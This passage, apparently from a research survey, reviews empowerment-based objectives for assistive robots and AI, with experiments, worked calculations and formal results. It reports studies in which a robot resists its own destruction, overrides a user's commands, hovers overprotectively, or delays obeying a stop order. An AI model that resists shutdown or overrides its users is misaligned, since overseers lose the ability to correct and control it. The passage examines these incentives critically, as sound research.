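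Some people would accept these terms and others would be outraged. The terms follow from the logarithm in the formula, not from anyone's choice. The logarithm makes losing half of a person's options count as a small loss when they have many to begin with.

The drive can also make a robot oppose choices that involve no danger. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a family with a new child has far fewer options for holidays, and that nobody wants a machine to stand in the way of having children for that reason. People often give up options, for example by signing a lease, getting married or sitting down to finish a piece of work, and a robot that measures only how many options they have will count each of these as a loss.

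### Experiments with robots in crowds

Most experiments have tested whether human empowerment makes a robot helpful, for example whether people reach their goals more often. Only one of the experiments below came close to measuring whether people are physically safer, by counting collisions in a simulated crowd.

For that experiment, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot to cross a space with five simulated pedestrians, as they describe in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its reward was

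R = 0.25 × task reward + 0.75 × human empowerment

The task reward gave the robot 1 point for reaching its destination. It took away 0.25 points for a collision and smaller amounts for coming within 0.2 metres of anybody. Neural networks estimated each pedestrian's empowerment over a one-step horizon, using a small map centred on that person that showed who else was nearby and how they were moving.

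Van der Heiden and colleagues compared their robot with four others in 500 test runs. The most informative comparison is with SARL, a robot that learned from a similar task reward without the empowerment term. Both reached their destinations 99 per cent of the time. The empowerment robot collided with a person in 0.1 per cent of runs and SARL in 0.2 per cent, a difference of less than one run in 500. ORCA, an older method with hand-written avoidance rules, had no collisions.

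The two learning robots differed much more in how much they disturbed people. Pedestrians took 10.7 seconds on average to reach their destinations around SARL and 9.1 seconds around the empowerment robot. They also took 9.1 seconds in a control condition where they could not see the robot and so never reacted to it. The empowerment robot therefore hardly delayed them, though its own trip took 10.9 seconds, compared with 10.6 for SARL. It also moved more smoothly. In one example, it waited while three people passed, and everybody reached their destination, whereas SARL overtook two people, made another person change course, and arrived before three of the five pedestrians had finished.

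Thirty volunteers then each steered one on-screen pedestrian across the robot's path and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot got the highest ratings, and the differences between the robots were statistically significant.

The study is good evidence that the drive can make a robot more considerate, but weak evidence about safety, because the robot also had explicit penalties for collisions, and SARL was about as safe with similar penalties alone. Testing how human empowerment affects safety would require removing the penalties and counting the collisions again.

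*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses human empowerment to judge robots rather than to drive them. Researchers usually score a robot in a crowd by its arrival time, collisions and distance from people. Baddam and colleagues argue that these measures miss how much the robot limits what people can do. In their simulations, human empowerment differed significantly between navigation methods and matched intuitions about polite behaviour. They too modelled only people's movement. A robot trained on human empowerment should score well almost by construction, so the metric is more useful for comparing robots not trained on it.

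### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistive robots more commonly work by inferring what the person wants. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and gives each a probability. Whenever the person acts, the robot raises the probability of the goals that would make that action likely and lowers the others.

Suppose a robot's list of a person's possible goals contains two equally likely doors, one on the left and one on the right, and people step towards the door they want nine times out of ten. After one step to the left, the robot gives the left door a probability of 90 per cent, and after two steps almost 99 per cent. But if the person wants a light switch on the left, which is not on the list, the robot will give the left door the same high probability. Human empowerment avoids this mistake because it needs no list of goals.

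Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020, in a small grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. One version of the robot inferred the goal, and another raised the person's empowerment, which it estimated by trying 1,000 random sequences of actions and counting the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

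| What the robot did | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Inferred the goal with every square as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
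| Knew the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference worked better, because the person always reached the goal and got there sooner. When the list was wrong or too long, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the robot learned nothing new and they stayed stuck for good. A robot with the empowerment drive would have moved the block, because it was taking up a square that the person could use.

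Goal inference still depends on the robot's list of candidate goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that keeps updating this list as the situation changes, and the person can override its help. But the method assumes that what the person wants is on the current list.

Empowerment has a different weakness. A robot may give people influence that serves none of their goals, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A robot could infer the person's goal when it has good evidence and use empowerment when it does not. This also makes sense for safety, because a robot that is confident about the wrong goal can do more damage than one that keeps the person's options open.

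### Landing a spacecraft with help

Du and colleagues also tested their idea on people, which they believed nobody had done successfully before. Twenty volunteers played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. It was not given the flags' location and relied on the player's last 20 inputs instead.

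Du and colleagues used a shortcut because computing empowerment was too slow for a live game. From each situation, the copilot simulated ten random sequences of commands and measured the variance of their end points. This variance is only loosely related to empowerment. Two possible end points at −10 and +10 have a variance of 100 but give 1 bit of empowerment, while nine evenly spaced ones from −4 to +4 have a variance of about 7 but give 3.17 bits. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance, even though they would leave the player with less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut assumes about the same amount of noise everywhere. In the grid world, the shortcut freed the person in 99 to 100 per cent of trials, but more slowly than calculating empowerment itself.

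After 25 practice rounds, each volunteer played 50 rounds with a copilot that had this bonus in its reward and 50 with one that did not. The order varied between volunteers because people improve as they play. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier, averaging 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55. They rated their own control higher too, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

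The copilot helped mainly by steadying and slowing the craft, without being told to. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot became mildly overprotective, overriding the player and hovering. Hovering preserved the option to go anywhere, which landing would have removed, but landing was the only thing the player wanted to do.

Because the player and the copilot flew the same craft, the bonus measured how manoeuvrable the craft was, not what the player alone could make it do. The study is therefore evidence that keeping a machine controllable helps its user, but it has little to do with protecting people from injury.

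### Effective empowerment

Human empowerment is calculated as if the person might do anything. This is useful when the robot knows nothing about them, but it also makes the robot work to provide options they would never use. Effective empowerment instead measures how much information the person's actions carry about later states, given how the person actually behaves. Potential empowerment, the version used so far, is the maximum of this quantity over all possible behaviours.

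Suppose a corridor leads to three rooms, and a person goes to the kitchen and the office equally often but never to the boiler room. Their potential empowerment at the junction is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and their effective empowerment is 1 bit. A barrier that diverts everyone from the boiler room to the kitchen lowers potential empowerment to 1 bit but leaves effective empowerment unchanged, so a robot that follows effective empowerment will not remove it. If the barrier diverts people from the office to the kitchen, both of the person's usual choices lead to the same room, so effective empowerment falls to zero and the robot has a good reason to remove the barrier.

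Somebody who always goes to the office has an effective empowerment of zero at the junction, whether the way is open, blocked or on fire, because an action that is certain in advance carries no information. If everything a person does is predictable, their effective empowerment is already zero before an accident, so the accident can't lower it. Real people are never quite that predictable, but the drive will still protect more predictable people less than others.

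Myers and colleagues introduced a way to estimate effective empowerment from recordings, without a forward model and without asking what the person wants. Their robot looks a random number of steps ahead, and a setting called γ controls the average: about ten steps if γ is 0.9 and about a hundred if it is 0.99. The method is "contrastive", meaning that networks learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones:

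1. Record the person and the robot acting together. From each recording, take a situation, the actions that both of them chose, and a later state.
2. Train a network to match each situation and pair of actions with the state that really followed, out of a batch that also contains states from other recordings.
3. Train another network on the same matching task without showing it the person's action.
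4. Subtract the score that the network from step 3 gives to the later state from the score that the network from step 2 gives to it. Apart from a constant, the difference estimates log [P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation)].
5. Reward the robot with this difference, let it practise, and repeat with the new recordings.

For example, suppose a person turns left or right equally often, and nine out of ten left turns end in the kitchen and nine out of ten right turns in the office. The kitchen has a probability of 0.5 before the turn and 0.9 after a left turn, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. A left turn that ends in the office gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as for the faulty lamp panel, because the two channels have the same error rate.

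The robot adds up these rewards over time, so unlike the greedy rule it can do something now that will help the person only later. Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and what people want. If the robot looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β describes how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the minimum that people can expect to get. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state and that, across all the people the robot might meet, no state is more desirable than any other. This second assumption is a poor fit for safety, because it treats lying injured below the dock as something that people want as often as standing on it.

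In the grid world with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the *AvE* method but ended up about as good. With five or more blocks, it did much better than the *AvE* method, which did worse than a robot that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the methods in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human players. In a cramped kitchen, the robot and its partner scored 91 points with the new method, 69 when the robot acted at random, 39 when it inferred the partner's reward, and 5 with the *AvE* method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they scored 8.4 with the new method and about 6 with each of the others. The robot learned, for instance, to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot.

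These results measure how well the method helps simulated people. Before it could protect anybody, a robot would have to recognise a person's actions from its own sensors, which the simulation supplied directly. The method also learns by trial and error, which is acceptable in a simulation but not next to a loading dock. It also matters whose empowerment the robot raises. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how helping one person can harm a bystander.

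*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) is the newest test with people, but it used a language model rather than a robot. The model was trained to help programmers by completing only the code that was easy to predict, so that it stopped where the programmer had a real choice to make. Eighteen people compared it with an ordinary assistant without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent preferred it. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. A bad suggestion only wasted a few seconds of a programmer's time, so the result is not evidence that the method can prevent injuries.

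## Staying responsive to the human, and combining the three drives

A robot that preserves its own empowerment and the worker's can still end up alone at the far end of the warehouse. Its own empowerment gives it a reason to avoid a worker whose movements it can't predict, and human empowerment gives it no reason to come back. In the laser simulation, the person's empowerment score was the same wherever a distant robot stood, and a robot that plans only a few steps ahead doesn't account for how useful it could be after a long drive. Salge and Polani therefore added a third drive, which they propose as a partial substitute for Asimov's Second Law.

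This drive uses transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. From a person to a robot in situation r, it is

E_t(r) = max I(A_h;S|r), over all distributions p(a_h)

where A_h is a sequence of the person's actions and S is the robot's sensor reading at the end of it.

### Operational proximity

A robot that keeps this score high stays in what Salge and Polani call "operational proximity", where the person can affect it. A robot that responds to hand signals from behind a glass wall is in operational proximity, but one locked in a cupboard beside the person is not, even though it is physically closer.

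Salge and Polani computed the score for the simulated room in which the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too near. The robot sensed only its own position. The map showed a faint ring of higher values around the person, at the shutdown distance. A robot on the ring stops if the person steps towards it and carries on if the person steps away, so the person's movement affects where it ends up. If there are just two possible end positions, the person has 1 bit of influence. The score is zero if the robot is so far out that it is beyond the person's reach within the horizon, or so close that it stays off whatever the person does.

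In another simulation, the robot moved in the same direction as the person whenever it had a clear view of them. The score was now high wherever the robot could see the person without being shut down, and the best positions were some distance from the person. On the open floor of the grid from the earlier examples, a person has as much influence over a copying robot's position as over their own. The score is the same whether the robot is 3 squares away or 30, but falls to zero if the robot rolls behind a pillar. Salge and Polani programmed the robot to copy, so the simulation shows why such a robot would stay in view of a person, but not that a robot would start copying by itself.

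### Reacting consistently

A person can influence what the robot senses in two ways. The person can act directly on the robot or its surroundings, by pushing it, shutting a door in front of it or triggering its shutdown. The person can also do something the robot reacts to. For example, the person raises a hand, the robot's camera picks this up, and the robot moves. The robot can strengthen this second kind of influence by reacting more consistently, because its position then depends more on what the person did.

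van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, isolated the reaction route by measuring capacity from one agent's action to the other agent's next action. They trained pairs of simulated agents. A "speaker" knew which landmark was the target and could send one symbol at a time, and a "listener" had to get there. Both earned a reward for the listener's closeness to the target, and in one version they also earned one for transfer empowerment.

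In the simplest task, three symbols were enough to name three coloured landmarks, and the extra reward made performance worse, raising the listener's average distance from the target from 0.221 to 0.414. In the hardest task, the listener could not see the landmarks and had to avoid six obstacles, so the speaker had to steer it all the way. Here the extra reward reduced the average distance from 0.520 to 0.440 and the rate of hitting obstacles from 0.603 to 0.266. When van der Heiden and colleagues repeated a single symbol, the listener moved steadily in one direction for every symbol except one, which made it wait. Listeners trained without the extra reward never used the waiting action. A drive towards responsiveness had in effect produced a stop signal, though only between two simulated agents that learned together.

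If a robot reacts consistently, people can learn what it reacts to and use their movements as simple gestures to direct it. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) provides some evidence that people can learn to direct a machine this way. Twelve volunteers moved a cursor to targets using a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a random angle. Without knowing where the targets were, the software tried up to 30 angles, for ten rounds each, and looked for the one with the highest mutual information between the volunteer's commands and the cursor's movements. In under 30 minutes, the volunteers were steering much better than they did with random angles.

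For some of them, however, the software settled on a half-turn, so the cursor moved in the opposite direction to the hand. People adapt to that quite easily, but it shows that a robot can react consistently without obeying. A robot that always goes left when somebody points right has the same transfer empowerment as one that goes right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping which outcome follows which goal leaves the information unchanged, even if every goal now fails. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a keyboard with scrambled keys. Because people press keys more randomly on a confusing keyboard, the team tried to avoid such results by also rewarding the software when people's commands were less erratic, but transfer empowerment has no such term.

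Obedience also requires the robot to distinguish orders from other behaviour. The copying robot follows a person in the same way whether they are beckoning to it or walking to lunch. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from following a spoken order. The robot would need another source of information about what people want, such as a task or an understanding of language, before its responsiveness became useful to them.

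### Why the influence should run from human to robot

Transfer empowerment also works in the other direction, from the robot's actions to the person's senses, and either direction keeps the two together. Salge and Polani prefer human-to-robot because any reaction it relies on is the robot's, and the robot can adjust its own behaviour. In the other direction, the reactions are the person's. The robot cannot redesign those, and people should not have to become more responsive to suit a robot.

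The person and the robot also share a limited amount of control, so a person who fully determines where the robot goes leaves the robot with none. In the room with the shutdown distance, human-to-robot transfer empowerment rose in the same area around the person where robot empowerment began to fall. A robot that maximised its influence over the person would have an incentive to take control away from them.

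Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove a general limit of this kind in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent's "plasticity" as how much its observations influence its actions. If two agents interact only with each other, the plasticity of one equals the empowerment of the other. Over any one stretch of time, the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the stretch and how many actions and observations the agent has. The limit does not apply across different stretches, so a robot could follow signals for a while and then work on a job. But it can't maximize both control and responsiveness at the same moment, so somebody has to decide how to balance the drives.

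### The game companion

The fullest test of the drives in combination comes from a computer game. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, described a companion character that helps a player through a dungeon of rooms, corridors and enemies. The player acts first in each turn, then the companion, then the enemies. Each character can take a step, shoot in the direction it is facing or do nothing. The companion chooses the action with the highest combined score:

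score = 0.5 × player empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion empowerment

The companion averages each part over what the player might do next and looks two steps ahead. Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion to the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experimenting, and gave the player the largest to put the player's safety first.

The companion shot enemies that were about to kill the player as long as the weight on the player was above zero, whatever the other weights were. At first, this worked only if the player was nearly dead. In most games, a character with one health point left can do everything that a healthy one can, so a companion looking two steps ahead calculated no loss from a wound that would not kill the player within those steps. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the model so that an action succeeds with a probability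 equal to the character's remaining health divided by its maximum, and otherwise has no effect. On the open floor of the grid, this lowers the one-step score of a player at half health from 2.32 bits to 1 bit. The companion then tried to prevent wounds as well as deaths. This change relies on an assumption about injury that the designers added by hand.

With its own empowerment as the only drive, the companion would have stayed in the room instead of following the player through a corridor, just as the physical follower robot did not enter a narrow passage. Transfer empowerment raised the value of squares near the player, and when this term had a weight of at least 0.3, the companion went through. In open rooms, it tended to stand on squares diagonal to the player. Characters in this game cannot move diagonally, so the companion was close by without being directly in the way.

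At first, the companion tended to flee from the player because it treated everything the player could do as equally likely, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" assumption. Before the companion averages over the player's possible actions, it discards any that would probably reduce its own empowerment from above zero to zero. It still considers actions that might only hurt it. This removed the companion's reason to flee, but the trust was built in, so the companion would have trusted a reckless player as much as a careful one. A real robot with the same assumption would also overlook the possibility that somebody is about to switch it off.

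The hardest scenario put the companion and the player under threat at once, and only the player could survive being shot. The companion got out of the way and let the player take the hit. It then killed the player's attacker before the next shot could be fatal, and dealt with its own attacker last. When Guckelsberger and colleagues repeated the scenario with only one health point for the player, the companion saved the player and died. They report this result for both their default weights and higher weights on the player. The 2017 article by Salge and Polani describes only the version in which the companion saves itself, and in places credits the study to a different paper. Readers who know the study only from that article may therefore think the companion was more selfish than it was.

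These results all come from a few staged scenarios with perfectly predictable enemies. Guckelsberger and colleagues recruited no human players, and they warn that their weights may not suit another game.

Changing the weights can turn a helper into an adversary. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, did this using the same kind of score, with a weight of −0.5 on the player's empowerment, 0.5 on the character's own and 0.1 on transfer empowerment. The transfer term again ran from the character to the player, and it kept the adversary within striking distance. A robot's influence over a person is as useful for harming them as for helping them, which is a further reason to prefer the human-to-robot direction.

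### Ranking the drives or weighing them

Designers could rank the drives, as Asimov ranked his Laws. The robot would choose the action that is best for human empowerment, using transfer empowerment only to break ties and robot empowerment to break any that remain. Designers could instead combine the drives in a weighted sum, like the companion's.

Suppose a forklift is about to block an aisle that the worker might want to use. The robot can stop the forklift by getting in its way, but this would wreck the robot. It can also stand near the worker or drive off. The scores below are invented. The last two columns show the weighted sums for two sets of weights, listed in the order human, transfer, robot.

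| Action | Human (bits) | Transfer (bits) | Robot (bits) | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the forklift | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Stand near the worker | 4.90 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Drive off | 4.90 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.45 | 4.45 |

Under a strict ranking, the robot blocks the forklift, destroying itself so that the worker can reach 32 places instead of about 30. With the companion's weights, it stands near the worker. With more weight on its own empowerment, it drives off.

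The 2016 companion paper suggests that a strict ranking of the drives could replace hand-tuned weights. A year later, Salge and Polani explained that this would probably fail because two actions nearly always differ slightly in human empowerment, so the robot would hardly ever consider the other drives. Exact ties are common in a game where the score is a count of squares, but much rarer on a real robot, whose estimates contain random errors. With a strict ranking, the robot would act on even those errors.

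A weighted sum avoids this problem but lets the robot trade a person's life for something else. Suppose the forklift is about to crush the worker. If the robot blocks it, the worker keeps 3 bits of empowerment and the robot has none. If the robot drives off, the worker has none and the robot keeps 5. With the companion's weights, blocking scores 1.5 and driving off scores 1.0, so the robot saves the worker. But if engineers fit the robot with an arm and better sensors that raise its own empowerment to 10 bits, driving off scores 2.0, and the robot leaves the worker to be crushed even though the weights are unchanged. Designers who use a weighted sum would have to recheck it after every upgrade.

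One compromise is to rank the drives but treat small differences as ties. With a margin of 0.2 bits, the robot would stand near the worker in the table's example and would still block the forklift when the worker's life was at stake. But someone has to choose the margin, and a robot that may give up 0.2 bits of the worker's empowerment at every move can give up a lot over a day.

### Could one long-term drive replace all three?

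Salge and Polani propose a less arbitrary way to settle the trade-off, starting from a thought experiment. A robot can either scratch one person slightly or let every robot on earth, all of them peaceful, be destroyed. A strict reading of the Three Laws forbids the scratch. Salge and Polani think some harm must be small enough to accept here, because people would otherwise lose the machines that carry out their orders and protect them, and would have to work hard to replace them.

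These later harms all affect people, so human empowerment would include them if the horizon were long enough. (The scratch, like the burn on the forearm, would hardly affect it.) Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment over a sufficiently long horizon would look after itself and respond to people without a separate drive for either. The other two drives would then be short-term substitutes for one long-term drive. Neither paper tests this idea, though the companion paper contains an early form of it, claiming that protection of both characters follows from general support for the player.

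A small calculation shows how the long-term drive might lead a robot to protect itself. Suppose only the robot can lift a heavy shutter in the warehouse. In ten steps the worker can reach 16 places with or without the robot, so the worker's score is 4 bits either way and gives the robot no reason to protect itself. In a hundred steps the worker can reach 64 places (6 bits) if the robot is working and 32 (5 bits) if it is not, so the robot's survival adds 1 bit to the worker's score. If the worker or another robot can also lift the shutter, that difference disappears. The long-term drive would therefore make a robot protect itself only when people need it, whereas robot empowerment makes it do so regardless.

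The argument for responsiveness is weaker. If the worker can signal the robot to fetch any of four tools and can see which one arrives, the robot's reactions may add as much as 2 bits to the worker's empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be identical if the person and the robot both sensed everything. But real people and robots sense different things, and a robot can often increase a person's empowerment more by other means, such as by propping open every door in the building and then leaving. Salge and Polani would keep the two scores separate for now, because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment.

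Another obstacle is that the usual open-loop calculation cannot represent a person who gives a signal, sees the robot misunderstand, and corrects it. This kind of exchange is a large part of directing a robot.

The closest thing to a test is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, though it uses a different measure. It analyses a robot that tries to maximise people's long-term power, scored by how many possible goals they could reach and how reliably. In a toy model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually prevents its own destruction but lets people pause it, unless they depend too much on its help or are too likely to use the buttons. This supports the conjecture about self-preservation, including the part about people needing the robot.

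The same paper also proves that a robot that must eventually do either A or B, as a person chooses, asks for confirmation a suitable number of times and then obeys. If the person makes a mistake one time in ten and a goal loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, one confirmation is best. However, the proof assumes that the robot gives no weight to people's power at later times. The robot obeys because it measures whether people can reach their goals, so the result shows little about what a longer horizon would add. The paper also argues that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because capacity takes no account of human mistakes. A robot using the discounted measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* would obey at once.

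Data from people suggest that a long horizon can work against responsiveness. Reddy and colleagues reanalysed recordings of people playing Lunar Lander with an assistant that prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands. Commands that carried more information about the very next moment went with worse results in the game. Over the whole round, up to 1,000 steps, more information went with better results, because a player who has not crashed can still influence what happens later. A long horizon therefore rewards protection, as the conjecture requires, but it does so even when the machine overrides its user. This is fine as long as the machine is right about the crash. If it is wrong, the user needs it to respond immediately, and a robot with only the long-term drive would do so only if it judged from its own mistaken predictions that responding was worthwhile.

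## Measuring what people can achieve instead of what they can influence

Empowerment counts every result a person can bring about, including results nobody would want. A robot that increases people's empowerment can therefore give them a lot of influence while leaving them unable to do anything they care about.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed an example in November 2026 in which a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one. There is also a board of seven on-off switches that control nothing. The robot can make either the doors or the switches respond to the person, but not both. The person has three steps.

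With the switches working, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore turn on the switches and keep the doors shut. The switches also give more empowerment if we count only the final situations, as in the earlier grid examples, with 6 bits against 2.32 for the doors. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap without limit.

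The example is artificial, but most environments contain far more detail than matters for people's goals. Someone who wants a clean room does not care where each speck of dust ends up.

### Capability and individual power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed counting the goals a person could reach. They revised the theory in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The robot starts with a list of goals somebody might have. Each goal is the set of situations that count as reaching it, such as all those in which the worker is in the canteen.

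The person's goal-attainment capability for goal g in situation s, written C(s,g), is

- 1 if the goal is already reached in s;
- 0 if it is not reached and nothing more can happen;
- otherwise γ times the average of C(s′,g) over the situations s′ that could come next.

Capability is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced slightly for every step it takes because the discount γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a worker who is certain to reach the canteen in three steps has a capability of 0.97. If the worker gets there only half the time, the capability is 0.49.

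Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and usually set to 2. If a person can reach either of two goals for certain, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and their power is 1 bit. If they can reach each of four goals half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and their power is 0. Without the exponent, their power would be 1 bit in both cases. These examples leave out the person's current situation, which in the full theory always satisfies some goal and adds 1 to the sum. In the room with the switches, a robot that follows individual power opens the doors, because working doors let the person reach four goals for certain, or 2 bits, while working switches don't let them reach any.

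To compute a person's capability to reach a goal, the robot needs a model of what the person would do if they had that goal. It runs the model for every goal on the list and never estimates which one the person has, so it cannot make the mistake of the goal-inferring robot that put a block on top of the goal because it was confident about the wrong goal. Heitzig and Potham prefer this approach because people's goals change and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour.

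The model can also include people's mistakes. The panel whose two buttons each produce the other's colour has an empowerment of 1 bit. Individual power is also 1 bit for somebody who knows about the swap, but anyone who trusts the labels has a capability of zero for both colours. On the loading dock, the worker walking backwards still has high empowerment because they could easily step aside. But if the robot predicts that the worker will take two more steps back whatever they are trying to do, their capability for nearly every goal is already close to zero.

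### Where the formula comes from

*A Fair Objective* derives individual power from a list of conditions, or axioms, that a measure of power should meet:

1. Only the capabilities count, whichever goals they belong to, and power rises whenever one of them rises. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Any measure that meets these conditions must be built on a sum with one term per goal.
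2. Moving capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as the capability rises.
3. Delaying every goal by the same amount does not change which situation ranks higher. The terms must then have the form C^ζ, with ζ above 1.
4. If two parts of somebody's life do not affect each other, their power in both together is the sum of their power in each. This forces the logarithm.

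Setting ζ to 2 makes the power scores symmetric, though the axioms allow other values. Someone who can choose freely among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. If chance picks one of the k goals regardless of what the person does, the score is minus log₂ k only when ζ is 2. The formula for capability is even less settled, because the axioms allow other ways of averaging over uncertain results, and the paper openly picks the simplest.

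The preference for reliability in step 2 is the most debatable condition. Suppose somebody reaches one goal 90 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Raising the first to 100 per cent adds 0.19 to the sum, while raising the second to 40 per cent adds only 0.07. The robot would therefore favour goals that people can already reach fairly reliably. That makes sense as a brake on the robot's actions, but it is a poor rule for helping somebody with a disability whose most important goals are also the hardest.

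### Menus, confirmations and commitments

*A Fair Objective* proves results about three behaviours besides pause and destroy buttons, using toy models with a single person. One is limiting the number of options the robot offers. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could, but people make more mistakes with long menus. The model assumes that the person is a fixed number of times more likely to pick the option they want than any particular other one. The table shows what happens when that number is 20 and ζ is 2.

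| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 | 6.64 |

The best number of options is about (20 − 1)/(ζ − 1), or 19 when ζ is 2. With that many options, the person picks the wrong one nearly half the time, which is tolerable for low-stakes choices such as ordering lunch but not for operating a crane. Setting ζ to 3 reduces the number of options to 9 or 10 and raises the success rate to about 70 per cent. In the model, a wrong choice only means a missed goal. A robot that could predict the damage from a wrong choice would presumably offer fewer options.

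The robot decides how often to ask for confirmation in a similar way. The person chooses A or B, and the robot asks them to confirm until they have answered k times in all. If all the answers agree, it obeys, and otherwise they start again. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, the capability for the outcome the person wants is

C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq)

where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the probability that every answer is right, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the probability that the answers disagree.

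In the earlier example, with an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount of 0.99, asking for one confirmation is best. Capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. With one confirmation, the robot does the wrong thing about 1.2 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 calculation gave two as the best number of confirmations because it did not discount the round in which the person succeeds.

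Whether the robot should ask for confirmation depends heavily on γ. If goals lose 20 per cent of their value with each step, the robot should obey at once, because capability is 0.72 without a confirmation and 0.59 with one. But the same γ applies to all of a person's goals. If designers choose it with parcel deliveries in mind, the robot may also ask "are you sure?" when somebody shouts at it to stop, unless its forward model predicts the harm the delay would cause. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to ask more often once it gives weight to the person's later power, because a person whose order is pending still has a choice to make.

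The remaining result is that the robot has reason to make commitments. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person can reach one goal for certain, which gives 0 bits. If it plans a response to each button but does not label them, the person has to guess and gets what they want half the time, which gives −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, and the person presses the right one 95 per cent of the time, they have 0.85 bits, so the robot will label the buttons. More generally, if the person is perfectly rational and the robot can bind itself to a complete plan, committing to its best plan is never worse than keeping its options open, and usually better, because the person can plan around it, as a worker can with a robot that is certain to stop at the yellow line.

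But by the same arithmetic, labelled buttons are better than no choice only if 2p² is greater than 1, where p is now the probability that the person presses the right button. The person must therefore get it right more than about 71 per cent of the time. A robot that estimated a lower probability would do A without asking, and the user could never get B.

*A Fair Objective* offers other behaviours only as hypotheses, for example that the robot would follow social norms that help people reach their goals. If everybody in the warehouse expects oncoming traffic to keep right, a robot that keeps left will cause collisions and lower people's power.

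### Dangerous tools

Whether a robot should hand somebody a dangerous object depends on what happens later, so the robot needs to score the whole future. For one person, and with the simplest settings, each future step scores −1/X, where X is the sum of the person's squared capabilities, or roughly the number of goals they can reach. The robot adds up these scores, discounting later ones. Going from 1,000 goals to 500 lowers the score by 0.001 per step, while going from two goals to one lowers it by 0.5, so the robot mainly tries to keep people from being left with almost no reachable goals.

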